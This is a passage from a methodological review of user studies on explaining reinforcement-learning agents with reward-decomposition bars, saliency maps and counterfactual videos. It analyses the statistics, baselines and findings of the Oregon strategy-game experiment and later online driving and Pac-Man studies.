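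For people who work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers propose measuring how well the team completes its task. An employer would care about this, but a strong agent can produce a good team score even if its human partner understands nothing. They also propose counting conflicts, such as two partners starting the same job or getting in each other's way. Explanations should reduce conflicts directly, but conflicts are hard to define and count. A drop in conflicts also doesn't prove that people understand the agent's reasons, because they could avoid conflicts just by knowing where the agent is going next.

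### Self-reports

The most common self-report scales in this field derive from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman and colleagues, who define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. Participants rate how much they agree that, for example, the explanation is satisfying, has sufficient detail and is useful to their goals. The items are consistent with each other, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect consistency.

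The evidence that the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones is thin. Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers rate explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30, a large difference that was only marginally significant with so few people. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors. A well-designed chart of inaccurate component values has none of these visible faults, so this test gives little reason to expect that people would rate it low.

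The standard questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The ratings show how hard the task felt but not whether the effort led to understanding. For example, someone who barely looks at a chart may report a very low workload.

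*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether satisfaction ratings can detect an empty explanation. 189 people were asked to choose the best ages for hypothetical Americans to claim their Social Security pensions. After each practice question, one group read a useful explanation, for example that people with long lifespans should file later to get larger monthly payments. Another read an empty one, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The third group got no explanation. In the test that followed, answers were off by an average of 2.52 years with useful explanations, 3.05 with empty ones and 2.87 with none. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were useful or empty.

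This is strong evidence against using satisfaction as a substitute for a test, although the explanations taught people a task rather than describing how an agent made its decisions. Hase and Bansal similarly found that ratings of explanation quality did not appear to predict how much the explanations helped. Gyevnar and Towers add that question wording and the mix of participants can easily affect ratings.

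Self-reports are still worth collecting. People may refuse to use an explanation they find tiring or unpleasant, however well they score with it. Confidence ratings also identify people who are wrong but certain, who may be worse off than if they had seen no explanation. And self-reports are sometimes related to performance. In Shymanski and colleagues' study, people who felt better prepared by the practice made smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.39. But they gave these ratings after seeing how far off each of their test answers was, so the correlation may partly reflect that they knew their results.

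### Choosing the comparison

A comprehension score means little without a control group, because people can learn a lot about an agent by watching it. Anderson and colleagues' control group saw the game, the agent's actions and the game score, but no explanation. The difference between the groups measures what the explanation added. A stricter control is an explanation with no useful information, since it also takes up people's time and gives them something to read. For reward bars, this might be a similar-looking chart that shows total values without the components.

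Researchers must also decide whether each participant sees one kind of explanation or several. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) reports one study of each design. The first was between-subjects. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so practice with one kind couldn't affect results for another, but differences between people add noise to this design. The second was within-subjects. Everyone saw reward bars, videos of alternative actions and a combination of the two, so the researchers could ask which they preferred. The combination was always shown last, so practice may have raised its scores.

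Participants usually have to pass a comprehension quiz before they start. Septon and colleagues let people continue only once they had answered every question correctly, while Towers and colleagues removed those who got both introductory questions wrong. A quiz helps rule out misunderstood instructions as the cause of a low score. But it also means the results apply only to people who can learn to read the chart, and they may be a minority of those who will eventually see it.

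Attention checks are used to exclude people who click through without reading. Amitai and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a check or finished implausibly fast, which reduced their first study from 147 people to 115 and their second from 50 to 49. Septon and colleagues recruited 164 people for each of two studies and kept 127 in one and 159 in the other. Towers and colleagues used no attention checks and later wrote that they would add them.

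Exclusions can bias a comparison even when each one is justified. Suppose a quiz on reward bars is harder than the control group's quiz, and a quarter of the people who take it fail and are excluded. Those who remain may be better at this kind of task than the control group, and would have scored higher even without the bars. Reporting exclusions by group and repeating the analysis with everyone included would show how much the exclusions affect the result.

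### Explanations that contain the answer

Leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the answer to the test question. Reward bars for every available action reveal the agent's next action, because the agent takes the action with the highest total. Anyone who can add up the bars can predict it correctly without knowing what the components mean.

One solution is to ask for the prediction before showing the chart. At each decision, Anderson and colleagues showed participants the game, asked what the agent would attack and why, and only then revealed its action and the explanation. A correct prediction therefore depended on what people had learned from earlier decisions. On the first of the 14 predictions, any benefit from the bars had to come from the tutorial.

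Hase and Bansal tested people on different cases from the ones they explained. Participants studied 16 examples of a model's decisions and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. Any improvement could come from the explanations or from studying the examples twice, so a design like this benefits from a control group that does both rounds without explanations. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases the model got right against those it got wrong, so that people who knew nothing about the model couldn't do well just by giving the correct answers. A test of reward bars could prevent the same problem by including decisions that most people would consider strange.

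A correction after the fact is also possible. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call an explanation leaking if an observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. For each case $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the observer predicts correctly with both the input and the explanation, and $b_i$ be 1 if the observer predicts correctly with only the input. Both are otherwise 0. With $n_0$ non-leaking cases and $n_1$ leaking ones, the score is

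$$\text{LAS}=\frac12\left[\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{non-leaking}}(a_i-b_i)+\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{leaking}}(a_i-b_i)\right]$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, and the explanations raise accuracy from 50% to 95% in the leaking cases and from 50% to 55% in the others. The ordinary gain is 37 percentage points, but the adjusted gain is 25 because it weights both groups equally. Hase and colleagues used a language model as the observer and developed the score for explanations in words. The score would not work for a full set of reward bars, because every case would leak and there would be no second group to average.

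An explanation that leaks can still be a good one. Hase and colleagues estimate that people's own explanations leak 85% to 97% of the time, depending on the task, and a passenger may want to know exactly what the car is about to do. Leakage is a problem only because a correct answer no longer proves that the person understood the reasons.

### What a guesser would score

Suppose a study shows three agents with three reward components each, as Amitai and colleagues did, and asks about every pair of components. That makes nine questions. If each has the three possible answers that Septon and colleagues offered, someone who guesses at random expects to get three right. The probability of getting six or more right is

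$$P(X\ge 6)=\sum_{k=6}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\left(\frac13\right)^{k}\left(\frac23\right)^{9-k}=\frac{835}{19683}\approx 0.042$$

A score of six is therefore fairly good evidence that a particular person was not guessing. It is much weaker evidence if the researchers look for the best scores in a group, because among 30 guessers there is a 73% chance that at least one gets six or more.

The average score of 30 people who are guessing has a standard error of about 0.26, so it would reach 3.5 only about 3% of the time. A group that averaged 3.5 would probably be doing better than chance, but its members would still get most of the answers wrong.

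Real people also don't guess evenly. Many will assume that an agent must prefer something and never choose "indifferent". If the agents do have a preference in every pair, someone guessing this way has a 50% chance of getting each question right, so they would average 4.5 correct answers and get six or more about 25% of the time. The control group's score is therefore a better baseline than the theoretical one.

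Short tests make it hard to tell people who understand an explanation from people who are guessing. Towers and colleagues asked four questions per explanation method, and each question had four possible goals. Someone guessing at random would get three or more right about 5% of the time, but someone who can identify the goal half the time would get three or more right only 31% of the time. The researchers wrote that they would ask more questions per method in a future study.

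### Separating a misreading from a misleading chart

A person may answer a question about an agent incorrectly because they misread the chart or because the chart was inaccurate about outcomes. Researchers can distinguish these causes by scoring every answer twice, once against the displayed values and once against what the agent does.

Take the HRA agent from the treasure example, which waits forever and collects nothing, although its bars for waiting show both treasure and gold. Participants see the bars and answer what the agent will collect after it waits: treasure, gold, both or nothing. These are invented results for two groups of 40 people:

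| | Both | Nothing | Treasure | Gold | Correct by the bars | Correct by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 28 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 70% | 10% |
| Group B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 25% | 25% |

Most people in group A read the chart correctly, and it misled them. Group B's answers look like guesses. A researcher who scored answers only against the agent's behaviour would conclude that group B understood the agent better, when its members had only failed to take in the chart's false information. Group A needs a better learning rule, while group B needs a better chart or more instruction.

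Double scoring works only for questions on which the bars and the behaviour disagree. When they agree, a wrong answer suggests a misreading or inattention. Double scoring also doesn't always show how someone reached a correct answer. Someone who answers "nothing" may have ignored the bars and noticed that the agent never moves. The control group's answers would show how common that is.

The same problem arises with real agents. Anderson and colleagues trained theirs with decomposed SARSA, so its bars described the policy it followed while exploring. The bars often showed large penalties for damage to friendly units, even when the agent attacked an enemy. In use, the agent apparently never attacked a friendly unit if it had any other option. A participant who wrote that the agent expected to harm its friends would have read the bars correctly, but would have been wrong to predict that it would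 harm them. The researchers' coding scheme allowed for this with a separate code for answers that described the agent as "paranoid" about penalties it should not expect.

Septon and colleagues trained HRA agents, whose bars can differ much more from their behaviour. They determined each Pac-Man agent's preferences from both its $Q$-values and its actions over several full games. If the $Q$-values and actions implied different priorities, a single answer key could not distinguish participants who disagreed with it because they misread the bars from those who read the bars correctly and were misled.

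## A laboratory experiment on describing and predicting an agent

In September and October 2018, 124 students at Oregon State University each spent about two hours working out how a game-playing agent chose its actions. Half of them saw reward bars. These students described the agent better, but the bars did not consistently help them predict what it would do. Anderson and colleagues reported the experiment in 2019, and *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) added an analysis of how the students made their predictions.

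### The game, the agent and the four groups

The researchers built their own strategy game because commercial ones have so many possible actions that observers miss important events. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quarters, which contain forts, towns, cities and other tanks, some hostile and some friendly. At each decision it must attack one quarter. It gains points for damaging and destroying enemies, and loses points when its own tank or its friends are harmed. Its first attack, for example, earned 21 points for damage and 100 for destroying the target. After destroying something, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health, and the round ends when it dies. The students followed 14 decisions over four rounds.

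The agent's reward has six components, which cover damage and destruction separately for enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. A small neural network estimates each component value, and the agent attacks the target with the highest total, so its reward bars are faithful to the computation. The researchers trained the agent on 30,000 games with decomposed SARSA, gradually reducing the share of its actions that were random from 90% to 10%.

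The researchers compared the bars with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a network's output. They made the maps by changing one property of one object at a time, such as its health or size, and recalculating a component value. The more the value changed, the brighter the object appeared. A row of five maps covered health, size, whether the object was a friend or enemy, whether it was a fort or city, and whether a tank was present.

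One group saw no explanation, one saw only the maps, one saw only the bars and one saw both. None of the students was majoring in computer science or had taken a course in AI.

| | No explanation | Maps only | Bars only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 31 | 31 | 32 | 30 |
| Studying engineering | 39% | 39% | 59% | 66% |
| At least 10 hours of strategy games | 84% | 68% | 75% | 87% |

Every session began with a 20-minute tutorial and three practice decisions. At each real decision, the students predicted the attack and gave a reason before their group's explanation appeared. The bars-only group saw 24 bars at a time, six for each of the four possible attacks. The researchers did not show the students the differences between actions that an RDX shows, or a shortened list like an MSX.

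### Descriptions of the agent

Each of four ideas was worth a quarter of the credit for the final description: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

Students who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw none (F = 8.37, p = .005). If explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about 5 of every 1,000 such experiments. The F statistic compares the difference between two group averages with the variation inside the groups:

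$$F=\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\cdot\frac{(\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2)^2}{s^2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes, $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average scores, and $s^2 = 938$ is the variance within the groups. Solving for $\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2$ gives a difference of about 23 points, nearly the value of one of the four ideas. That is a substantial improvement, although individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 31.

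To isolate the effect of the bars, the researchers compared all students who saw them, with or without maps, to all students who did not. Those who saw bars scored significantly higher (p = .012). The same comparison for maps gave a weaker result that was not significant at the usual .05 threshold (p = .086).

It is tempting to conclude that reward bars by themselves are better than no explanation. But half of the students who saw bars also saw maps, and their high scores raise the average for everyone who saw bars. If scores varied about as much in all four groups, the p-values correspond to an advantage of about 14 points for bars and 9 or 10 for maps. Here are two invented sets of group averages that fit these results equally well:

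| Average score compared with no explanation | Maps only | Bars only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each explanation helps by itself | +9 | +14 | +23 |
| The explanations help mainly in combination | −3 | +2 | +23 |

In both rows, students who saw bars average 14 points more than those who did not, and students who saw maps average 9 points more. But bars alone add 14 points in the first row and only 2 in the second. Only a direct comparison between the bars-only group and the group that saw neither can distinguish these cases. Anderson and colleagues write that students needed the combined explanation to do significantly better than those given no explanation.

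The experiment leaves open whether bars alone improve descriptions. With about 30 students per group, two averages have to differ by about 15 points for the difference to be significant. If bars alone really added 14 points, an experiment of this size would miss the effect more than half the time.

The groups also differed unintentionally, with engineers making up a larger share of the students who saw bars. In the group without explanations, engineering students scored somewhat higher than others (a correlation of 0.25). An effect of that size would account for about 4 of the 23 points between the group with both explanations and the group with none, so the imbalance is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

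The researchers also assigned explanations to 55 whole sessions of one to six students, but analysed the scores as if they had assigned each student separately. If something about a session affected everyone in it, the true p-values would be somewhat higher than the reported ones.

Gaming experience correlated with the description score mostly among students who did not see bars. The correlation was 0.44 without explanations and 0.31 with maps only, compared with −0.02 with bars only and −0.19 with both maps and bars. Perhaps the bars gave newcomers information that experienced players could work out from the game, although correlations from groups of about 30 are imprecise.

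### Credit for saying that the agent maximises its score

The tutorial introduced the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future". A student who remembered this description could easily write that the agent tries to get the highest score, an answer worth a quarter of the credit. Students without bars saw the game score but did not hear this description.

Of the students who saw bars, 58% (36) wrote that the agent maximises its score, compared with 16% (10) of the others. The rubric gave 25 points for this idea, which the tutorial nearly stated, so the 42-percentage-point difference accounts for 10.5 points on average, or about three-quarters of the estimated 14-point advantage for bars. The share may be larger, because the rubric also subtracted 15 points for naming a wrong objective, a mistake the tutorial's sentence would help students avoid.

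The students were right, and 42% of those who saw bars did not mention score maximisation, so the tutorial was not enough to earn every student the points. One student with bars accurately described how the agent adds up the penalties and rewards for each action and picks the action with the highest total. But the same description would fit any agent that chooses by summed component values.

Anderson and colleagues tried different weights for the rubric's small bonuses and deductions and found that the choice of weights made little difference. A comparison that left out the points for score maximisation would be a more useful check, but they don't report one.

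The rubric also treated the designers' intentions as the correct answer. Students earned credit for writing that the agent prefers healthy targets and lost 5 points for writing that it concentrates on weak ones. But at the sixth decision, a student without explanations correctly predicted the attack by choosing the enemy with the lowest health. A student who saw both explanations predicted wrongly, partly reasoning that the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (hit points, the game's measure of health). The rule that the agent prefers healthy targets may well be right most of the time, but a student can earn credit for stating it and still predict badly.

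### Predicting the next attack

Students' accuracy depended much more on which decision they were predicting than on the explanation. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the students without any explanation were right. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing at random among four possible targets.

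One of these was the tenth decision, which every student in the bars-only group got wrong. Guessing can't explain this, because the probability that 32 people all guess wrong is about 1 in 10,000. Many must have been following rules that led them to a wrong answer. One student, for example, chose the big fort with the lowest health.

The researchers suggest that these students needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health affected its decision. One student who had both explanations reasoned this way and answered correctly. But the group with both explanations was no more accurate than guessing, so the only evidence for this suggestion is a few written comments.

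Bars seemed to help most with enemy tanks, which the agent ignored unless there was nothing else to attack. Most students expected the agent to destroy a tank that was threatening a friendly city, reasoning that the tank was weak or dangerous. At all three decisions with an enemy tank, both groups that saw bars predicted more accurately than either group that did not. Students who saw bars tended to explain that destroying a fort earns more points than destroying a tank.

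The bars probably helped here because they showed that none of the six reward components is for damaging or destroying enemy tanks. A student could see from the charts that attacking a fort has large positive bars, while common sense suggests dealing with the tank first.

This is a plausible and useful role for reward bars, but the researchers noticed the pattern after seeing the results. If explanations had no effect, the two groups with bars would still be the top two on about one decision in six, or two or three of the 14. They were the top two on four, including a decision with only one enemy, where nearly everyone was right. The result is interesting because three of the four decisions involved tanks, and a new experiment could test that pattern directly.

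The opposite happened at the sixth, ninth and eleventh decisions, where students with both explanations were the least accurate and students with none the most accurate. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to too much information. That may be part of the reason, but explanations can also teach people a general rule that misleads them in an exceptional case. This may have happened to the student who wrongly applied the rule about healthy enemies at the sixth decision.

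No group was best throughout, and accuracy did not improve over the 14 decisions. However, everyone saw the decisions in the same order, so the later ones may have been harder, which could have masked some learning. A better test would be whether the groups with explanations increasingly outperformed the group without them as the session went on.

The researchers argue against combining the decisions into one overall score because the differences would cancel out. But if an explanation helps at some decisions and hurts as much at others, its average benefit is zero, and someone deciding whether to provide it would want to know that. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent's actions. Looking back in 2021, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues judged in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that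 bars had been more helpful than maps for prediction, but that results were highly inconsistent in every group.

Explanations can have a much larger effect when people see them before they answer. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action, read a written explanation and predicted again. With explanations from the paper's method, the odds of a correct answer were 4 to 18 times higher than with simpler explanations or none. These participants could use the explanation directly, so their task was easier than the Oregon test, which provides better evidence of a lasting mental model.

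### Imagining the next chart

The students' written reasons show that, when the bars were not on the screen, many imagined the next chart and predicted the action that would come out best in it. One wrote that an object would "provide the most damage rewards" and the most rewards for destruction. The table shows how many times the average student gave each kind of reason over the 14 decisions. One answer could contain several kinds.

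| Reason for the prediction | No explanation | Maps only | Bars only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state of the game | 11.6 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| An action seen earlier | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| An explanation seen earlier | – | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| The explanation expected next | – | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

Students who saw bars imagined the next explanation more than three times as often as those who saw only maps (p = .00005). In the group that saw both, 91% of the imagined explanations were about the bars alone. The bars-only group referred to the current state of the game significantly less often than the other groups, and had the lowest rate at 10 of the 14 decisions.

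The agent chooses by summing the component values for each target and comparing the totals. A student who imagines those values is following the same procedure, which is in one respect what a good explanation should achieve. But the values are hard to get right. A student can estimate the points for destroying a fort on the current map, but the bars also include everything the agent expects on later maps, which the student has not seen. An imagined chart can therefore favour a different target from the real one.

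The students may also have looked less closely at the game because of this habit. Anderson and colleagues point out that the bars and the map were in different parts of the screen and that time was limited. They did not track eye movements, so they can't confirm that students spent too long on the bars.

The comparison with maps is also somewhat unfair. A student who mentions an enemy's size and health may be describing the game or imagining a saliency map, since both show these properties. The researchers counted such answers as references to the game, so students probably imagined maps more often than the table shows. This wouldn't affect the difference in how often the bars-only group and the group without explanations referred to the game.

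### Mental demand and time

After the session, the students rated the task on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Those who saw bars, with or without maps, reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only maps (p = .007). The averages differed by about half a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.54). If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random student who saw bars would report more demand than a random student who saw only maps about 65% of the time.

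This comparison has the same weakness as the one for descriptions, because nearly half of the students who saw bars also saw the maps. It also leaves out the group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much demand the bars add to the game. A single rating also combines useful effort to learn how the agent works with wasted effort to find the right bar.

There is stronger evidence that both explanations together were too much. The group with both exceeded the time limit for a decision 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At every decision, its average time was also longer than the time for the game plus the extra time that bars and maps each added when shown alone. Students in this group also rated the time pressure higher than the sum of the separate effects would predict (p = .015).

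Part of the extra time may come from a difference in the displays. The maps-only group saw one row of saliency maps at each decision, while the group with both explanations had four. A student who looked at all four rows had far more to read than in the two separate explanations combined.

The researchers recommend showing explanations on demand, so that people can get help with difficult decisions and skip it for easy ones. A later study of a different kind of explanation, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, provides some support. Participants who revealed a detailed explanation step by step read more of it than those who got a summary, and reported a similar workload. Revealing reward bars in steps might also work, for instance by starting with two actions instead of four, but the Oregon experiment did not test this.

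### Fears left over from exploration

Decomposed SARSA left large penalties for harming friends in the agent's bars. These penalties were hard to detect from the agent's behaviour because, once trained, it almost never attacked a friend. Anderson and colleagues call this paranoia and consider it a kind of bug in the agent's value estimates.

A rough calculation shows how large such a penalty could be. On maps with two friendly targets, an agent that makes 10% of its choices at random attacks a friend 5% of the time. With the agent's discount factor of 0.9, all future decisions together count for at most 9 times as much as an immediate one, so the discounted number of future attacks on friends would be at most 0.45, even if the tank survived indefinitely. If each attack lost the agent 121 points, as many as it gained from its first attack, the bars would contain a false penalty of up to about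 54 points.

This penalty would vary by action. A tank that dies soon has fewer chances to attack its friends by accident, so the agent expects smaller penalties from attacks that shorten its life. The false values may therefore have changed the agent's choices as well as its charts. The participant whose description scored highest in the experiment made this point, writing that the agent had come to place a positive value on its own destruction because it expected to harm its allies if it stayed alive.

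Only eight students described the paranoia, and all eight were among the 62 who had seen bars. If bars made no difference, the chance of all eight coming from that group would be about 3 in 1,000, so this is good evidence that the bars revealed a fault that watching the agent did not. However, only 13% of the students who saw bars described it.

More students may have noticed the strange penalties than were counted, because the count comes from a single question at the end, which asked how the agent works and did not ask about faults. Others may have read the bars correctly without realising that anything was wrong. One student accurately wrote that the agent gave future damage to allies "a rather large negative value", but recognising the fault also required noticing that the agent almost never caused this damage.

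Even the students who noticed did not necessarily find the cause. One thought the agent was "afraid of what might happen if a map is generated" with four friendly forts. This was a sensible interpretation, since the agent would have to attack a friend on such a map. The answer earned credit under the rubric, but the researchers' explanation was random exploration during training. The bars don't show whether the agent would incur a penalty on an unlucky map or only by acting at random.

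Other research also suggests that exploration is hard for people to understand. *Grounding Insight* (2026) examined 816 statements from people who had watched agents learn and found that these viewers often mistook exploration for randomness or a failure to learn. The students in Oregon had even less information, because they saw only the finished agent.

Anderson and colleagues called their explanations "sound", a term they took from earlier work on explaining AI to non-experts. *Too much, too little, or just right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) defines an explanation as sound to the extent that each part of it describes the underlying system truthfully. Anderson and colleagues considered the bars sound because the bars showed the agent's values without simplifying or approximating them.

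The bars meet that standard as a description of the computation, because the agent did use the large penalties when it compared targets. But the tutorial described the bars as predictions of future score, and for the trained agent those predictions were often wrong. Calling the bars sound could therefore give readers too much confidence in them.

The researchers could have helped the students by explaining in the introduction that the bars show what the agent learned to expect while it was still making random moves. They could also have trained the agent with drQ, which learns values for the greedy policy. No published experiment appears to have compared how well people understand the same agent's bars under the two learning rules.

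### Limits and later experiments

The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to larger games. Their agent had four possible actions, while the strategy game StarCraft II has about 10²⁶. Even with four actions, the complete set of bars was demanding. The students may also have needed more than 14 decisions, or more than eight minutes for each. The researchers did not record characteristics, such as age, that might affect how people understand a game.

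About half the participants were engineering students and 78% had experience with strategy games, so they were not typical of the public. Their results may be a reasonable guide to how technically minded novices use reward bars. People with less experience might find 24 bars harder to interpret, or they might benefit more if the bars do make up for a lack of gaming experience.

Dodge and colleagues later suggested that people struggled to form a coherent mental model of the agent because the agent had no coherent model itself. It had learned values without learning to predict how the game would develop. They therefore built a different agent, which plans by predicting future states, for a game based on StarCraft II. In a study of 22 people, half saw these predictions and half saw the same display without them. Those who saw the predictions made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that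 drew on the explanation, and the others made 20. The difference is encouraging, but people who see more information have more to comment on.

The same group also adapted a military debriefing method to guide how people work with explanations. People state what they expect, describe what happened and explain why. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) asked people familiar with strategy games to look for errors in the planning agent's reasoning. Those who used the method were almost six times as likely to find any particular error as those who had only the explanations.

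This result may help explain why so few students reported the paranoia. They predicted each attack and then saw the outcome, but no question required them to compare the penalties in the bars with those the agent received. The later study used search trees instead of reward bars, so it is uncertain how much a structured review would help people find faults in reward bars.

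## Online experiments on identifying an agent's priorities

In the Oregon experiment, students had to describe an agent's whole method and predict its attacks. In later experiments, online participants had to answer a narrower question about which of two rewards an agent prioritized. People who saw reward bars did better than people who watched videos of the agent. But reward bars are unusually well suited to this question, and for one game the researchers derived the correct answers partly from the values the bars display.

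### Cars and Pac-Man agents with different priorities

In 2022, Septon and colleagues reported two experiments, one with cars on a simulated highway and one with the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. They gave the agents different priorities by changing their rewards. The cars earned these points:

| Car | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Being in the right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
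| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Each car lost 3 points if it crashed, and the drive ended. The charts had one component for each positive reward but none for crashes, so nobody could have learned from them that a car was avoiding a collision.

In Pac-Man, the agent earns 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost, which it can eat only while the ghost is blue. It loses 10 points for dying. The researchers multiplied these rewards by different weights to produce one agent that favoured normal pills, one that favoured power pills and one that favoured blue ghosts.

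The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups in a two-by-two design. Half saw reward bars and half did not. Within each half, some saw important moments and others saw typical ones. A moment counted as important if the agent's choice mattered a lot, which the researchers measured by the gap between the total values of its best and worst actions (in driving) or its best and second-best actions (in Pac-Man). They drew typical moments at random from the agent's play. The 127 participants in the driving experiment saw eight moments for each car, and the 159 in the Pac-Man experiment saw five for each agent.

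The groups differed in more than whether they saw the bars. People without bars watched short videos that ran from ten steps before each moment to ten steps after it. People with bars saw a still image and a chart, because the researchers thought a chart would take time to read. The videos therefore gave people information about behaviour that the still images lacked.

The two charts also differed. For driving, participants saw three bars for each of five actions. For Pac-Man, they saw only the four bars for the action the agent chose, because several joystick directions have the same effect. With the Pac-Man chart, they could not check whether a tall bar would have been just as tall for another action.

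### What the scores should be compared with

Both surveys let participants answer that an agent cared about two rewards equally, so the chance level is one third. Guessing only between the two rewards works better because ties are rare. The only tied pairs were lane changes and speed for the Basic car, which earns nothing for either, and normal pills and ghosts for the power-pill agent. If the surveys covered every pair, guessing between the two rewards would average 46% in driving and 44% in Pac-Man. A group that scores 45% is probably doing better than guessing among all three answers, but its members may have learned little more than that agents usually care about one reward more than the other.

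### Bars compared with videos

In both experiments, the groups with bars judged the agents' priorities more accurately. Septon and colleagues compared the groups with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks two groups' scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. These are the p-values:

| Comparison | Driving | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Bars at typical moments against videos of typical moments | .014 | < .001 |
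| Bars at typical moments against videos of important moments | .017 | < .001 |
| Bars at important moments against videos of typical moments | .014 | < .001 |
| Bars at important moments against videos of important moments | .018 | < .001 |

If the four groups were about the same size, a p-value of .014 means that a random participant with bars would outscore a random participant without them about 66% of the time. In Pac-Man, this would be at least 70%. The driving result is only moderately strong. Most of the tests were one-sided, and strictly correcting for four comparisons would raise each p-value slightly above .05. However, participants with bars did better in all four comparisons, and a single test comparing everyone with bars to everyone without them would probably have given a clearer result.

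Choosing important moments made less difference. It helped people who watched Pac-Man videos (p = .002) but not people who watched driving videos, and it did not significantly help people with bars in either experiment. The researchers suggest that it may still help when two priorities are close, and give success rates for two such cases:

| Hard case | Bars, important moments | Bars, typical moments | Videos, important moments | Videos, typical moments |
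|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Furious car (speed 8, lane changes 5) | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Blue-ghost agent (ghosts over normal pills) | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The bars helped people identify the priorities of the Fast and Furious car. The group that saw bars at important moments succeeded about half the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.69, above the chance level of one third. The interval for the group that saw videos of typical moments was 0.03 to 0.33, so they did no better than guessing and probably worse. Perhaps the videos misled them, since lane changes are easier to see than differences in speed.

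The evidence that the bars worked better at important moments than at typical ones is much weaker. The interval for bars at typical moments was 0.34 to 0.54, which overlaps heavily with the interval for important moments, and the researchers report no test of the difference.

For the blue-ghost agent, no group did better than random guessing. The agent's component values for ghosts and normal pills were nearly equal, so a careful reader of the chart could reasonably have answered that it prioritized both equally.

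The bars had little effect on how people felt about the explanations. In the driving task, the groups did not differ in confidence or satisfaction. In Pac-Man, average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 4.93 for videos of typical moments and between 5.34 and 5.39 for the other three groups. Videos of important moments were about as satisfying as bars, even though people learned less from them.

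### Adding a video of the action not taken

Bars show what an agent expects from an action but not what would happen if it took that action. Amitai and colleagues (2023) developed COViz to show what would happen. At a chosen moment, a simulator makes the car take its second-best action and then lets it drive normally for seven steps. The video shows this alternative car as a red rectangle moving away from the real one.

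The researchers used three cars whose rewards matched those of Good Citizen, Fast and Furious, and Dazed and Confused. They simulated 200 drives for each car and selected four moments at which the two actions led to states with very different total values. The 115 participants in the first study each saw one kind of explanation. The 49 participants in the second study saw bars for one car, videos for another and both for the third.

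*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), an earlier short report on these experiments, describes the same three possible answers, so random guessing would again average one third. None of the three cars has tied priorities, so someone who ruled out "indifferent" and guessed between the other two answers would average 50%.

| Explanation | Average score, first study | Average score, second study |
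|---|---|---|
| Summary videos only | 0.31 | – |
| Videos of the alternative outcome | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Bars and alternative videos | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Amitai and colleagues conclude that bars and alternative videos each led to better-than-random performance, but only the bars scored clearly above the chance level of one third. In the first study, 31 people guessing at random on nine questions each would usually average between 0.28 and 0.39, and the average with bars was 0.45. In the second study, people answered only three questions per explanation, and 49 guessers would usually average between 0.26 and 0.41. The average with bars, 0.48, is above that range, but the average with videos, 0.40, is within it.

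Only the combination of the two explanations reached the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two rewards.

The combination's advantage is large. In the first study, a person with the combination would outscore a person with bars alone about 76% of the time and a person with videos alone about 81% of the time (p < .001 for both). These percentages are the Mann-Whitney statistic $U$, which counts the pairs of people, one from each group, in which the first scores higher (ties count as half), divided by the total number of pairs. The difference between bars and alternative videos was not significant in either study (p = .22 and .064).

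The report is less clear about whether bars alone beat the summary videos. The researchers appear to give only one test against that control group ($U = 607$, p = .002), and their wording suggests that it tests the combination. But the combination and control groups had 27 people each, so $U = 607$ would give a p-value far below .002. The numbers fit a comparison of bars alone (31 people) with the control group much better. If that is what the test compared, it supports the earlier driving experiment's finding that bars help.

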